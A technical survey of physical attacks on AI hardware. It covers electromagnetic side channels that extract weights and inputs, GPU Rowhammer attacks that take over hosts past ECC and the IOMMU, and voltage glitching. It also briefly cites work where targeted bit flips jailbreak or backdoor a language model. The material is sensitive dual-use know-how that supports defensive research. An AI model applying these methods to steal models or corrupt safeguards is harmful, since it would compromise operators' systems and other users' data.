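Kraken improves on BarraCUDA's signal prediction in two ways. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and in this network one instruction multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs. BarraCUDA predicted the signal from one thread and treated the rest as noise, while Kraken adds up the predicted bit changes for all 16 results. Kraken also combines several moments in a trace at which the chip uses the same weight. With three moments combined, the correct value of one weight ranked first among the candidate values after just over 10,000 traces.

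The average for the simpler version is less clear, because the paper gives it as both 100,000 and 300,000 traces. The paper contrasts this with the "millions" that BarraCUDA needed. That figure is fair for the old Jetson Nano, but BarraCUDA also averaged 300,000 on the Orin Nano. Kraken's target was harder, though, because Tensor Cores do more at once and the chip ran at a higher clock speed.

The Kraken attack also required the researchers to choose the model's inputs. They set three of every four inputs to zero, so that each sum depended on a single weight. This is easy if the attacker can feed any image into a camera's neural network. It doesn't work on a language model, which first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers that the attacker can't set to zero.

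### An antenna a meter away

The Kraken study also includes a test without a probe on the chip. An RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The researchers tuned a software-defined radio, a receiver that digitizes radio signals, to the GPU's clock frequency. They placed its antenna 25 cm from the chip, and then 100 cm away with a glass panel in between.

The researchers tried to identify one weight in each of three matrices from 100 cm away. They assumed they already knew the seven other weights in the same sum, which left 5,106 candidates. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

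Horvath and colleagues estimate that an attacker without those seven weights would face up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) possibilities for each weight. The search also requires the attacker to vary one input while holding the rest of the sum constant, which a language model's fixed token representations prevent. The researchers call exploitation "not yet practical". But the antenna signal clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, because each token produced a similar block of activity.

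The proposed target is LoRA, a method that adapts an existing model by training a small set of additional weights. If the original model is public, an attacker needs only the additional weights, which are far fewer. But even a small language model usually has hundreds of thousands of these, and the experiment ranked candidate values for only three weights.

### Layer settings, inputs and outputs

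Stealing an architecture is easier than stealing the weights, because the signal for a whole layer is much larger than the signal for one number. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered the type, size, activation function and other settings of each layer in networks running on Google's Edge TPU, but none of the weights. It reports an accuracy of 99.91% on networks such as MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50. The Edge TPU is a small accelerator for devices such as cameras, and is a different chip from the TPUs in Google's data centers.

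Kurian and colleagues removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral development board, scanned the chip, and recorded traces where the signal was strongest. Earlier attacks used classifiers trained on known networks and failed on unfamiliar ones. Kurian and colleagues instead worked through the network one layer at a time, comparing the victim's trace with traces of possible layers run on the same device, so their method can identify a network that nobody has recorded before. However, the attacker must be able to load other models onto the device and set the victim model's weights to zero, and a thief with a locked product may be unable to do either.

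An architecture is worth less than the weights, particularly if the company used a published design. But BarraCUDA assumes the attacker already knows the architecture, so someone could recover the architecture first and then use BarraCUDA to extract the weights. No study cited here does both on one accelerator.

Inputs can leak from the same chip. In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images that an Edge TPU was processing, on several network architectures. They trained a generative neural network to turn the chip's electromagnetic signal into a picture. This matters for cameras that process faces or medical images, where the owner may care more about protecting the picture than the model. A generative network can fill gaps with plausible detail, so a sharp reconstruction may be inaccurate.

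The newest result, from *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, October 2026), concerns outputs. The researchers placed a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama 3.2 1B. The model ran on the board's CPU, not an AI accelerator, but the experiment shows what a language model's last step can leak. In that step, the model multiplies its hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers, by a large table to score every possible next token.

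The researchers recorded 120,750 traces while the model generated 50 sensitive keywords, such as "cancer" and "depression". A classifier identified the keyword in unseen traces with 97.2% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing. They also estimated the model's hidden state, which let them rank all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. For words that were not in the training data, the correct token ranked in the top 100 in 67% of cases. They could also recover the general meaning of a prompt from the hidden state, but not its exact words.

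The classifier's training and test traces came from the same collection, in which the model always repeated a greeting followed by the keyword. The researchers also fixed the processor's speed and used a signal from the board to mark the right moment. A real attacker would have to find that moment without the signal, in a conversation whose wording he doesn't control. Once he had trained the classifier, though, he would need only one trace to read a token, while recovering a weight takes thousands or millions.

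### The card's own sensors

GPUs measure their own power use and temperature, and on many systems any user can read the values. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used these readings to identify transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It did so without a probe, on a laptop GPU and on an A40, a data-center card.

They took about seven readings per second, the slowest rate they could achieve. An A40 can perform trillions of operations between readings, so the readings can't reveal any individual weight. But the readings show how heavily a model loads the GPU and how quickly the GPU heats up, both of which depend on the model's size and structure.

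The researchers recorded each model for 120 seconds at a time and trained classifiers on the recordings. The classifiers identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy and a vision model's with 91.25%. They also identified the number of layers and attention heads (parallel parts of a layer) from among the configurations they had trained on. The researchers let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording. They argue that an attacker could skip this step because a busy server runs the same model continuously. However, on a server that switches between models, each recording would start at a different temperature.

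Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a spy who rents part of a GPU and reads a sensor that covers the whole card. The attack on recurrent models in the previous section similarly used whole-card power readings on an A100. NVIDIA told the Energon researchers that operators should turn off this telemetry for partitioned GPUs and confidential computing. That is probably the easiest countermeasure to any attack in this section, but operators need the readings themselves, so they can only withhold them from tenants.

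The problem is worse on FPGAs because a tenant on a shared FPGA can build a voltage sensor from the chip's own circuits and sample it far more often. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) lists attacks that used such sensors to find layer boundaries and count neurons. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) cites work that recovered audio inputs from FPGA power measurements, where earlier work had recovered images. These results don't apply to GPUs, because GPU tenants can't build circuits.

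### Evidence from data-center chips

| Study | Hardware | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson boards (edge) | Weights from the first one or two layers |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano (edge) | Weights from the first layer |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | RTX 4090 (desktop) | Number of output tokens; one weight ranked first, with the rest of its sum known |
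| Kurian and colleagues | Edge TPU (edge) | Architecture |
| Pankner and colleagues | Edge TPU (edge) | Input images |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 CPU (edge) | Output tokens; general meaning of prompts |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | A40 (data center) | Model family, layers and attention heads |

None of these experiments recovered weights from a data-center chip. The closest physical measurement, listed by Kurian and colleagues, is a 2020 attack on the K40, an NVIDIA server card from 2013. It combined electromagnetic signals with recordings of bus traffic and recovered only the network's topology. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes correlation attacks that extracted secret parameters from AI accelerators in simulation. This is weaker evidence because simulated traces contain only the noise that researchers add.

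BarraCUDA predicts that its method would extend to large GPUs at a higher cost, with several probes recording different parts of the chip at once, but does not test this. As a very rough estimate, if every streaming multiprocessor adds the same amount of noise and the probe picks up all of them equally, the number of traces needed grows in proportion to the number of multiprocessors. An H100 has 132 and the Orin Nano has eight, so the 100,000 traces for the Orin Nano would become about 1.7 million for an H100, fewer than BarraCUDA collected on the Jetson Nano.

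If that estimate is even roughly right, obstacles other than noise protect a data-center chip. The attacker would have to recover billions of weights instead of a few thousand, without being able to choose the inputs to each layer. They would also have to keep the chip cool while measuring it. A server H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so a fan blowing on a bare chip is not enough, and the cooler sits where the probe should go. They would also need days next to a running server, because a stolen card would no longer be running the victim's model.

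### Shielding, noise, masking and shuffling

Metal shielding works well against a distant antenna. Horvath and colleagues expect it to solve the problem in the Kraken scenario without software changes. Most servers already sit in metal cases, while many gaming computers have a glass side. Shielding does little against someone who can open the case, and it doesn't stop an attacker from measuring the supply current.

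Adding noise slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. Ten times as much noise reduces r to about a tenth, so the attacker needs about 100 times as many traces. This would lengthen the BarraCUDA attack on the Jetson Nano from 10 days to almost three years. That gain is worthwhile, but the noise has to come from extra activity on the chip, which uses power and produces heat.

Masking hides the weight itself. The chip adds a fresh random number m to the weight w, multiplies both w + m and m by the input x, and subtracts one product from the other:

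(w + m)x − mx = wx

If the arithmetic is on integers that wrap around at a fixed size, w + m and m each look completely random, so neither signal alone correlates with the weight. The attacker has to combine the two signals, which makes the noise much worse. Bottinelli and Bos (2015) note in *Computational Aspects of Correlation Power Analysis* that such attacks on protected cryptography often need many millions of traces.

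Masking requires at least twice as many multiplications, plus a supply of random numbers. Activation functions are also harder to mask than multiplication because, for example, the output of the common ReLU function depends on whether its input is negative. The extra computation may be acceptable for a small network in a camera. For a company that runs language models on thousands of GPUs, halving their speed would cost far more than guarding the building.

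Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications, so the attacker doesn't know when the chip uses a particular weight. With 16 possible positions, the correlation at any one position falls to a sixteenth, and the attacker needs 256 times as many traces. Adding up the signal from all 16 positions can reduce this to about 16 times as many. Shuffling needs no extra multiplications, but it disrupts the regular memory reads that GPUs partly rely on for speed.

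Horváth and colleagues also suggest a defense with less overhead for 16-bit networks. The chip can start each sum in a convolutional layer with the bias, another secret number, instead of adding it at the end. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which means up to 4.3 billion combinations instead of 65,536. This does not work for the 8-bit networks they tested, which store the bias in a different number format.

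Neither BarraCUDA nor Kraken measures how well masking or shuffling would work on these GPUs, or how much they would slow the GPUs down. Such tests are also hard to interpret because, as Kocher (2015) points out in *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis*, a test can prove a device insecure but can't prove it secure in the same way. If a correlation attack fails after 10 million traces, the 28/r² rule suggests that r is below about 0.0017 for that prediction. An attack with a better prediction or probe position might still succeed, as Kraken's improvements over BarraCUDA illustrate.

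### Why the chip's logs stay empty

A chip can log only what its sensors and firmware detect, such as memory errors, resets, high temperatures and rejected firmware. A passive probe causes none of these. It sends no commands, does not change the chip's stored values or results, and takes only a tiny amount of energy from the magnetic field compared with what the chip uses.

Preparing and running the attack can leave evidence. Removing a heat sink usually means shutting the machine down, and the chip may overheat afterwards. Horvath and colleagues note that an overheated RTX 4090 could shut itself off and ruin the attack. If the attacker needs millions of runs with known inputs, a service may also keep a record of the requests. At BarraCUDA's pace, that is about 17 runs per second for 10 days. This evidence doesn't matter if the attacker owns the device, and measuring with an antenna outside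 the case doesn't require opening it.

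## Bit flips in GPU memory caused by repeated access

Rowhammer requires only permission to run a program on the GPU, while an attacker with a probe has to get close to the machine. Rowhammer also changes data instead of just revealing it. In the most serious demonstrations, an ordinary program used flipped bits to take over the whole computer. All the successful attacks described below were on workstation and desktop cards with GDDR6 memory.

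### Leaking charge

GPU memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory must refresh every row regularly, restoring the charge before the bits become unreadable. The GDDR6 standard allows up to 32 milliseconds between refreshes of a row. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured an interval of about 22 milliseconds on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6.

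To read data, the memory first activates the whole row that contains it, copying the row into a buffer. Each activation makes the charge in neighboring rows leak slightly faster. If a program activates a row often enough before its neighbors' next refresh, some of their bits flip, and the refresh then preserves the wrong values.

Flipping bits through repeated access has become easier as manufacturers have packed memory cells closer together. Older DDR3 memory needed about 139,000 activations before the first bit flipped. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) found that vulnerable bits on 16 A6000 cards typically flipped after about 11,000.

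Memory makers responded with a defense called target row refresh, in which the memory chip looks for frequently accessed rows and refreshes their neighbors early. But the chip can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers also access many decoy rows to keep it from tracking the row next to their target. The defense still slows attackers down, because every access to a decoy is one they can't use on that row.

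### Why GPUs seemed hard to attack

Rowhammer on CPU memory has been public since 2014. In 2018, researchers used a mobile chip's built-in GPU to flip bits in the memory it shares with the CPU. GPUHammer was the first published Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card.

Lin and colleagues had to overcome several obstacles. An attacker needs to know which addresses are in neighboring rows, but NVIDIA keeps the layout secret and hides physical addresses even from administrators. Reading GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, roughly four times as long as reading CPU memory, and GPUs refresh their memory more often, so a simple program can't activate rows fast enough to flip bits. The memory also had an undocumented defense, and there was no open test equipment for studying GDDR6.

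A timing side channel revealed the memory layout. Memory rows are grouped into banks, each with one shared buffer, so switching between two rows in the same bank takes longer than reading twice from one row. Running many threads at once brought the attack close to the maximum of about 500,000 activations per refresh period, five times as many as a simple program achieves. This was enough to activate both the decoys and the real target.

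Researchers tested four of a graphics card's 384 memory banks and found eight bits that they could flip. Across five image-recognition models, a single flip reduced accuracy by between 56% and 80%.

One flip can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. In the 16-bit format these models used, one bit gives a weight's sign, five give its exponent and ten give its digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and far exceeds the other terms in its sum. That bit is 0 in any weight smaller than 2, as nearly all of them are. Most flips on the A6000 also go from 0 to 1, including 347 of the 379 in one of Hu and colleagues' tests.

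### From eight flips to thousands

Three more attacks became public in April 2026. GDDRHammer activated the rows on both sides of the target, which reduced the activations needed from about 13,000 to 8,500, and attacked several banks at once. Hu and colleagues found flips with it on 16 of the 17 A6000 cards they tested, at rates between 233 and 4,051 per gigabyte.

*GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) found more than 1,100 flips on the RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) produced relatively few flips but used them for the most damaging attack of the three. In August, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 150 times as many flips per gigabyte as GDDRHammer had on the A6000.

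| Study | Flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000 | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, *GPUHammer* | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of image models |
| Hu and colleagues, *GDDRHammer* | 758 | Took over the host with the IOMMU off |
| Wan and colleagues, *GeForge* | 18 | Took over the host with the IOMMU off |
| Lin and colleagues, *GPUBreach* | 45 | Took over the host with the IOMMU on |
| Lin and colleagues, *GPUThor* | 114,488 | Took over the host with the IOMMU and ECC on |

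These rates are extrapolations. The figures for GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUThor each come from four banks, or half a gigabyte of a 48 GB card. The studies also used different cards or test conditions. GPUHammer's method found eight flips in the original study, 11 when Hu and colleagues repeated it and 22 in the GPUThor study. GPUThor's published rate is about 7,000 times GPUHammer's, but the ratio was 2,602 in the GPUThor study's side-by-side test on an A6000.

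Earlier attacks found few flips because they barely reached the number of activations needed to flip a bit. GPUThor activated the important row up to 110,000 times per refresh period, 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer, which implies that GPUHammer reached about 17,000. The weakest bits that GPUThor measured on the A6000 needed about 12,300 activations, so GPUHammer could flip only the weakest bits.

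Earlier teams had mostly accessed the decoys as often as the real row. Lin and colleagues found that GPUs merge some repeated requests for the same row into one activation, so requesting the row more often has little effect. They found a way around the merging. They also found that the memory's defense acts much less often than earlier teams had assumed, so the researchers could use more activations on the real row.

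The RTX A5000 was the most vulnerable card tested, with about 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. The best attack on DDR4, a common type of CPU memory, has reached 550,000. The first GPU attacks therefore caused few flips more because the attacks were weak than because GPU memory is resistant.

Causing more flips also speeds up the attack, because most flips occur where the attacker can't use them. Taking control of the A6000's memory took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method, most of it spent looking for a usable flip, and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's. Both times are for a card with ECC off.

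### From GPU memory to the host

Changing a weight damages one model. Changing a page table can give the attacker control of all the GPU's memory.

Programs on a GPU use virtual addresses. The GPU looks up each address in a page table to find the real location of the data, and the driver keeps this table in GPU memory. A program isn't allowed to edit its own page table, because it could then point its addresses at other programs' data.

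Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to page 20, which is 10100 in binary. If one bit flips, the entry becomes 11100 and points to page 28. If page 28 contains another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can read and edit that table like ordinary data. They can then change its entries to point to any page on the GPU, without any further flips.

The hard part is getting both page tables into the right places. The driver normally keeps page tables away from user data, but it places new ones among that data when their usual region fills up. The researchers learned to trigger this and predict where the new tables would go. Even then, Hu and colleagues could use only 9.2% of the flips they found.

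In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues used this control to steal secret keys from another program that was using NVIDIA's cryptography library. They also copied a language model's weights from GPU memory. Copying weights this way is much faster than recovering a large model's weights with an electromagnetic probe, which might take months or years, but the attacker's program has to share the GPU with the model.

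Each page table entry also has a field specifying whether the page is in the GPU's own memory or the computer's main memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge changed this field to reach main memory, where the attacker can alter the operating system's data and gain administrator rights. Once Hu and colleagues had found a suitable bit flip, their attack took an average of 63 seconds to reach main memory.

The IOMMU can block this step because the attacker can't edit its tables from the GPU. But many computers run with the IOMMU off. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, says it is off by default in BIOS settings, and the GPUThor study describes this as common on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

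GPUBreach took over the host even with the IOMMU on. The NVIDIA driver runs on the CPU with high privileges and keeps some of its data in memory shared with the GPU, so the IOMMU has to let the GPU write there. The researchers corrupted this data, which the driver used without checking, and made the driver write to memory it should not have touched. This gave them administrator rights. According to Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, the attack exploits memory-safety bugs in the driver (The Hacker News, 2026).

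The IOMMU worked as designed here, since it only controls where the GPU can write and does not check whether the data is safe to use. NVIDIA could fix these driver bugs without changing the hardware, but other bugs of the same kind may remain. The IOMMU also doesn't protect data in the GPU's own memory, because the GPU reads that memory without going through the IOMMU.

Taking over the host matters less when the attacker rents the whole server, because such a customer usually has administrator rights already. On a machine that runs several customers' containers, which share one operating system, it would give the attacker access to every customer's data. On a personal workstation, any malicious program that can use the GPU could take over the machine.

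### ECC with one, two and three flips

NVIDIA recommends turning on ECC as the main defense. ECC on these cards can correct one flipped bit per block of data and detect two. A small code of the same kind, with four data bits and four check bits, shows why three flips are a problem.

Number seven of the eight bits from 1 to 7, with data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check bits in the rest. The eighth bit is a check on the whole word. The memory sets the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

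- Group A: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Group B: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Group C: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- The whole word: all eight bits

If one of the numbered bits flips, the groups that contain it will have an odd number of 1s. If group A counts as 1, B as 2 and C as 4, the values of these odd groups add up to the position of the flipped bit. In the table, the word starts as eight 0s.

| Flipped positions | Odd groups | Whole word | Diagnosis | Result |
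|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A and C (1 + 4 = 5) | Odd | One flip, at position 5 | Corrected |
| 3 and 5 | B and C (2 + 4 = 6) | Even | Two flips, positions unknown | Detected but not repaired |
| 3, 5 and 7 | A (1) | Odd | One flip, at position 1 | Miscorrected |

In the last case, the memory's error correction flips the bit at position 1, which was correct. Four bits are now wrong, but every parity group is even again, so the GPU counts this as a successful correction. The program then uses the bad data, and no check reports it.

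NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code it uses. GPUThor infers from the pattern of errors that each block of 128 bits (16 bytes) has eight check bits. If so, the code must differ in some detail from the one in the example, where seven groups can number only 127 positions, and seven of those hold check bits, leaving room for 120 data bits. Even so, GPUThor reports observing both detected double flips and a miscorrected triple flip.

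Lin and colleagues first tested with ECC off to see how often it would have to handle multiple flips in the same 16-byte block. In four banks on each of four cards, they found about 189,000 flips, including 387 cases of two flips in a block and two cases of three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

The researchers then turned ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the cloud company that rented them the other three cards didn't allow it. The A6000 produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent data corruption. The same card had shown no triple flips with ECC off, so testing a card with ECC off does not reliably show whether it is safe with ECC on.

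The silent corruption affected a bit that the team could use to attack a page table. The program kept running because the GPU reported only a corrected error. The GPUBreach method then gave the attacker administrator rights on the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. The result is important but relies on a single triple flip on one card.

Double flips are more common, and the team found a way to use them too. After detecting an uncorrectable error, the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, and it can still use the corrupted page table during that time. The attack on the host needs less than one millisecond, but it works only with the IOMMU off. The team could use 26 of the 94 uncorrectable errors in this way.

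Even a double bit flip that gives an attacker no other benefit stops every program on these cards until someone resets the GPU. The A6000 had about one such error per hour of hammering, which would make a cloud GPU unavailable for an estimated 22.7% of the time.

ECC is still worth turning on because it defeats the four earlier attacks and greatly slows GPUThor, which took about four days to find suitable flips on the A6000 instead of less than a minute. Yet it is often off. In the GPUBreach study, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slows the A6000 by up to 10%, so customers who pay by the hour have a reason to leave it off.

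### Memory without known flips

Attacks on several other types of memory have failed. Researchers attacked GDDR7 cards without success, according to a news report in Tom's Hardware.

| Memory | Tests that found no flips |
|---|---|
| HBM2 | A30, in the GPUThor study |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090, in the GPUThor study |
| GDDR6 on cards from the newer Ada generation | L4, L40 and several workstation cards, in the GPUThor study; eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, in the GDDRHammer study |
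| GDDR7 | Cards mentioned by Tom's Hardware |

The two studies classify the Ada workstation cards differently, and Hu and colleagues call the cards' memory GDDR6X. None of the 25 cards they describe used GDDR7, so the evidence on GDDR7 is the most limited.

These tests don't prove that the memory is safe. GPUThor tested only one gigabyte on each of these cards, with methods developed for older cards. The A6000 seemed fairly resistant in 2025, when only eight flips were known. Lin and colleagues suggest that the other cards may have a different version of target row refresh, or may not be vulnerable. Two of the cards without flips, the A10 and the mobile RTX 3080, use processors from the same family as the vulnerable cards, so the processor design alone doesn't explain the difference.

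HBM is vulnerable in principle. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations. But the testers used special equipment to control the memory directly, whereas an attacker has to send requests through the GPU and get past its defenses. None of these five studies reports a bit flip on an H100.

GPUThor's claims about data-center cards go beyond its test results. The A100 and later data-center GPUs can limit the effects of an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, so an attacker can't easily crash other customers' work. GPUThor argues that a triple flip would still get past the ECC on these cards and let an attacker take control. This follows from how the ECC works, but someone would first have to produce a triple flip on such a card, and the A30, which uses the same processor design as the A100, produced no flips.

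The paper also predicts that multiple bit flips will defeat on-die ECC, an extra layer of error correction inside HBM3 and GDDR7 memory chips that corrects some flips before the data reaches the GPU. It bases this on a recent attack that defeated on-die ECC in DDR5, a type of CPU memory. That attack shows that on-die ECC is not a complete defense, but it doesn't show that the same attack would work on GPU memory, which has different timing and possibly different defenses.

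Many edge boards use LPDDR, a low-power type of memory, and researchers have flipped bits in several generations of it. None of the five GPU studies tested an AI edge board such as the Jetson, so how well these boards resist bit flips is unknown.

### Targeted flips in a language model

A random bit flip in a language model may have no noticeable effect, since the model has billions of weights and most changes to a single weight are small, but an attacker who can choose which bits to flip can do more. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025), cited in the GPUThor paper, claims that 25 or fewer targeted flips can jailbreak a language model, making it answer requests it would normally refuse. Other research has used bit flips to insert backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger.

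Choosing which bits to flip normally requires a copy of the model, which is easy to get if its weights are public. The attacker also has to place those bits in memory cells that can flip in the right direction. With only 16 flips per gigabyte, this is very difficult to do for 25 specific bits at once.

An attacker who controls the page tables avoids most of this difficulty. After one successful flip, the attacker can overwrite any weight in the GPU's memory, and could change thousands of weights or replace a small model entirely without hammering the memory again.

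An attacker can also change the code that uses the weights instead of the weights themselves. In the GPUBreach study, Lin and colleagues altered a single branch (a point where a program chooses between two paths) in the GPU's copy of NVIDIA's matrix library. Image models that had been up to 80% accurate fell to 0%. An operator who compared the weights with the original file would find nothing wrong, and reloading the weights wouldn't help unless the GPU also reloaded the library.

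### Stronger ECC, activation counters and integrity checks

Stronger ECC is the most direct extension of the cards' existing protection. Chipkill, a scheme designed for servers, can correct more flipped bits in one block. It would repair the double flips that now crash the card and make silent errors much rarer. But an attacker who can produce enough flips in one block could still get past it, and more check bits would take up more memory and bandwidth. The existing ECC already uses about as much of both as some cloud customers will accept.

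Activation counting prevents the flips. The memory counts how often each row is activated and refreshes the neighboring rows before there are enough activations to flip a bit. Decoys don't help the attacker, because every row has its own counter. The A6000 has about 25 million rows, so 14-bit counters would take up roughly 44 MB, or less than 0.1% of its memory. The slowdown is probably a bigger drawback, since the memory has to update a counter at each activation and pause for extra refreshes when a count gets too high.

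A simpler version, called refresh management, counts activations per bank and makes the memory controller pause when there have been too many. GDDR6 and DDR5 both support it, but products don't necessarily use it. Hu and colleagues note that recent studies found no CPU using it with DDR5. Some GDDR6X chips apparently do use it, which might explain why GPUThor failed on the RTX 4090. Refresh management can also create a new weakness. The GPUThor paper lists *Not so refreshing* (2025), an attack on GPUs that exploits this defense, among side channels that leak data.

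Integrity checks stop the GPU from using data damaged by bit flips, though they don't prevent the flips. The memory stores a cryptographic checksum with each block and recalculates it when the GPU reads the block. Unlike ECC, a good checksum detects three flips as reliably as one. But it can't repair them, so an attacker could still crash the GPU repeatedly.

Checking all the memory would add a lot of overhead, but checking only the page tables might not. According to Hu and colleagues, a program that allocates as much of the A6000's 48 GB as it can needs less than 1 MB of page tables. Protecting the page tables would stop every attack described here that takes over the host, but not GPUHammer, which flips bits in the weights. For a company that runs language models, full activation counting would be better because it protects both the weights and the page tables.

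All of these changes except some forms of page table checking probably require new hardware. Lin and colleagues note that nobody has measured the overhead of most of these defenses on GPUs. For existing cards, NVIDIA could change the driver to keep page tables farther from user data or place them unpredictably. Keeping them apart is not simple, because rows up to 15 places apart by address can be physical neighbors. Owners can already turn on ECC and the IOMMU, watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, and avoid running untrusted programs on the same GPU as a valuable model.

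## Faults forced by voltage, clock or electromagnetic pulses

Rowhammer corrupts data in memory. An attacker can also make the processor calculate a wrong result by disturbing its voltage or clock, or by firing an electromagnetic pulse at it. ECC doesn't catch these errors, because the memory computes its check bits from whatever number the processor sends, even if it's wrong.

### Timing margins

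At each tick of a chip's clock, registers send their values through a chain of logic circuits, and other registers store the result at the next tick. The result has to arrive in time:

clock period ≥ time through the slowest chain + setup time

The setup time is how long the receiving register's input must be steady before the clock tick. At 1 GHz, the clock period is 1,000 picoseconds. Suppose the delay through the slowest chain of logic gates and the setup time add up to 900 picoseconds, leaving a margin of 100. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a dip that slows everything by 15% stretches the 900 picoseconds to 1,035, and the result arrives too late. Raising the clock to 1.2 GHz also causes an error by cutting the period to 833 picoseconds. In either case, the register stores an old or partly updated value, and the chip goes on calculating with it.

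Some chains of logic gates are longer than others. In a simple adder, for example, a carry may have to pass through every digit, so sums with long carries fail before the rest. A mild disturbance therefore spoils only some results, while a severe one crashes the chip. The attacker needs a disturbance between these extremes, and *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), a survey of attacks through power controls, notes that this range can be very narrow on some devices.

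Electromagnetic pulses cause errors in a small area. The attacker sends a short high-voltage pulse through a coil held over the chip, and the changing magnetic field induces a voltage in the chip's wiring. This voltage is −dΦ/dt, where Φ is the magnetic flux through a loop of wiring, so a faster change induces a larger voltage. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), which tested such pulses on small neural networks for embedded devices, reports that they can work through the chip's package. Laser attacks are more expensive and usually require opening the package.

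### Faults through software

GPUs save power by lowering their clock speed and voltage when their workload is light. On many chips, software with administrator rights can also change these settings, so an attacker who controls the host may not need any equipment to cause faults.

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* credits Sabbagh, Fei and Kaeli with the first attack of this kind on a GPU, which they called "overdrive" and published in 2020. They set the GPU's voltage and frequency to combinations outside its specifications, which caused random errors in running programs. They targeted AES encryption on an AMD GPU, where wrong outputs can help an attacker work out the key. A follow-up attack made an image-recognition network misclassify its inputs.

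In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked image models on three consumer GPUs, the GeForce MX230, GTX 1050 and GTX 1650. They assume the attacker is a cloud operator who can't read a customer's protected memory but controls the GPU's driver. They point out that the attacker can keep both frequency and voltage within their permitted ranges by combining a high frequency with a voltage too low to support it.

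Random faults on the GTX 1650 reduced the accuracy of four models by only 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points. A network adds up so many products that one wrong product rarely changes the answer, and the error does not carry over to the next image. A flipped bit in a stored weight can do more damage because the network uses that weight for every image.

The researchers then searched each model for the intermediate values that affected its answer most, and timed about ten faults to hit them. Average accuracy fell from about 98% to 31%. When they used one set of targets for all images instead of choosing a new set for each, accuracy fell to 37%. They also tried to make LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, mistake one digit for another of their choice. This worked 67.9% of the time, whereas a random wrong digit would match their choice about 11% of the time.

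These models are tiny by current standards, and the tests ran on ordinary PCs, with containers in place of a cloud's virtual machines. Finding the sensitive values also requires a copy of the model, which the operator in this scenario can't simply read from the customer's memory, so the attack is more plausible against a public model than a secret one.

Software can also cause faults in security checks. The survey *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) describes VoltJockey, a 2019 attack on a Google Nexus 6 phone. The phone's ordinary software and its protected software share a processor, so an attacker with administrator rights over the ordinary software could lower the processor's voltage while the protected software checked a signature. This could make the phone accept an unsigned program as trusted, with a reported success rate of 4.6%.

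### One skipped check at startup

A fault in the security processor during startup can give the attacker control of the device until it restarts, whereas a fault in a model's arithmetic usually spoils one answer. The first code to run at startup checks a signature or key before allowing the next firmware to run, and stops if the check fails. If a voltage dip makes the processor skip the instruction that stops it, the attacker's firmware runs.

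In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) attacked NVIDIA's Tegra X2, which combines a CPU and a GPU for use in robots and cars. The chip's permanent startup code contains a loader that NVIDIA uses for testing. The loader runs any program it receives without checking a signature, and NVIDIA disables it in finished products by setting fuses in the chip. The researchers attached a transistor to a Jetson TX2 module, an edge board with this chip, and briefly shorted the supply voltage while the startup code was checking the fuses.

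The first successes came after about eight hours of automatic attempts. Once the researchers had narrowed down the timing, they could start the hidden loader reliably in less than ten seconds, and they used it to extract the startup code and the keys that decrypt the next stage. The eight hours don't include the time they spent working out undocumented parts of the chip, for which leaked source code for an earlier Tegra helped considerably. But an attacker could build the finished method into a small implant that repeats the glitch each time the device starts.

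NVIDIA confirmed the weakness and told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips have countermeasures. A firmware update can't easily fix the X2, because its startup code is part of the chip.

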